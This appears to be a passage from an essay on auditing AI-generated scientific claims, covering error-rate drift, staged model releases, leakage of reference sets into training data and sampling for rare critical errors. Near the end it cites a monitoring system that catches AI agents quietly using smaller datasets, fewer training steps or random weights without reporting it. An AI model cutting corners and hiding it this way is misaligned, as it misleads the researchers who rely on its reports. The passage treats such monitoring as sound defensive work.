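By the time the laboratory finds that its error rate has risen, it has already released claims with the higher error rate. After seven weeks it has released 7,000 of them, and about 280 are wrong. Rechecking them all would take 14,000 hours, or about seven years of one person's work, so the laboratory has to narrow the search.

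A signal may be a false alarm, so the laboratory should first audit a fresh sample. If the sample confirms that the error rate has risen, the laboratory estimates when the rise began. With a CUSUM chart, the usual estimate is the point just after the score was last at zero. Comparing that date with the configuration records may reveal which change was responsible.

If the old configuration is still available, the laboratory can run it on the same questions and compare the answers. Any new errors will be among the answers that differ. If 5% of the answers differ, experts might check 350 claims from them in 700 hours, and should find at least 140 (40%) wrong, compared with 4% in a random sample of the released claims. The comparison still misses errors that both configurations make.

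When the old model is no longer available, the laboratory can first recheck claims that people have acted on and the kinds of claim that had the highest error rates in the latest sample. It should also notify everyone who received reports from the affected period, because they may know which claims they relied on and the laboratory usually doesn't.

### Objections to the schedule

A long series of small changes could do as much damage as a new model without triggering a fresh sample. Suppose the laboratory ignores one new failure per change in a reference set of 300, because its results vary that much between runs. Ten wording changes could then add ten failures, or 3.3 percentage points, even though each change passed the test. The laboratory could miss this increase if it compares each version only with the previous one. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar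 practice in training, where an accepted version can become the reference for the next. The laboratory should instead compare every version with the last one that had a full audit, as with device updates under an FDA plan. It can also count wording changes and check 60 fresh claims after every fifth. These steps work well for errors that the reference set can reveal, but for the rest the laboratory depends on its weekly samples, which are slow.

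Staged releases are harder to deal with. A provider may send a tenth of its traffic to a new version before switching everyone over, so a week's claims come from two versions. If the old version's error rate is 2% and the new version's is 4%, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%, a change that a sample of 300 can't detect. If the provider reports which version answered each request, the laboratory can sample the new version's claims separately. An ordinary sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors in 30 claims rules out only error rates above 9.5%. If the provider doesn't report the version, the laboratory may not even know that a staged release is under way. There is no good statistical remedy for that, but the laboratory can ask for a fixed version in its contract.

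Reference sets can also leak into training data. Each time the laboratory runs its tasks on a hosted model, it sends the questions to the provider, and a later model may have memorised the answers. A memorised task can't reveal a loss of ability, so a 300-task set of which half has leaked is only as sensitive as a set of 150. The laboratory can keep some tasks in reserve and replace part of the set regularly, running old and new tasks together once so that the results stay comparable. The sample of fresh claims gives better protection, because the claims come from questions nobody had asked when the provider trained the model. Leakage is therefore most harmful for wording changes, because the schedule checks those with the reference set alone.

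A sample small enough to check in practice will probably miss rare serious errors. Suppose one claim in 10,000 contains a mistake that could injure someone or waste a year of work. At 1,000 claims a week, the pipeline makes about five such mistakes a year. A sample of 300 claims has a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 30,000 claims, or 60,000 hours of checking. Acceptance sampling was not designed to catch such rare errors. The 1989 military standard says that its plans don't suit defect rates of a few parts per million. An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), allowed the buyer to have every unit inspected for critical defects.

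A laboratory can do the same for claims it knows to be critical, such as a drug dose or the result that decides which project to fund. If these make up 2% of the output, checking all of them occupies one person full-time, at 40 hours a week. Software can check every run for known kinds of failure. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes a system that follows AI-run experiments from start to finish to detect agents that use a smaller dataset, fewer training steps or random weights without reporting it when an experiment is difficult to run.

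Both measures work only if someone foresaw the danger. There is no good defence against a serious error of an unexpected kind in a claim that nobody had marked as critical. Repeating a result independently before acting on it would limit the damage, but people would have to do that every time, whatever the last audit found.
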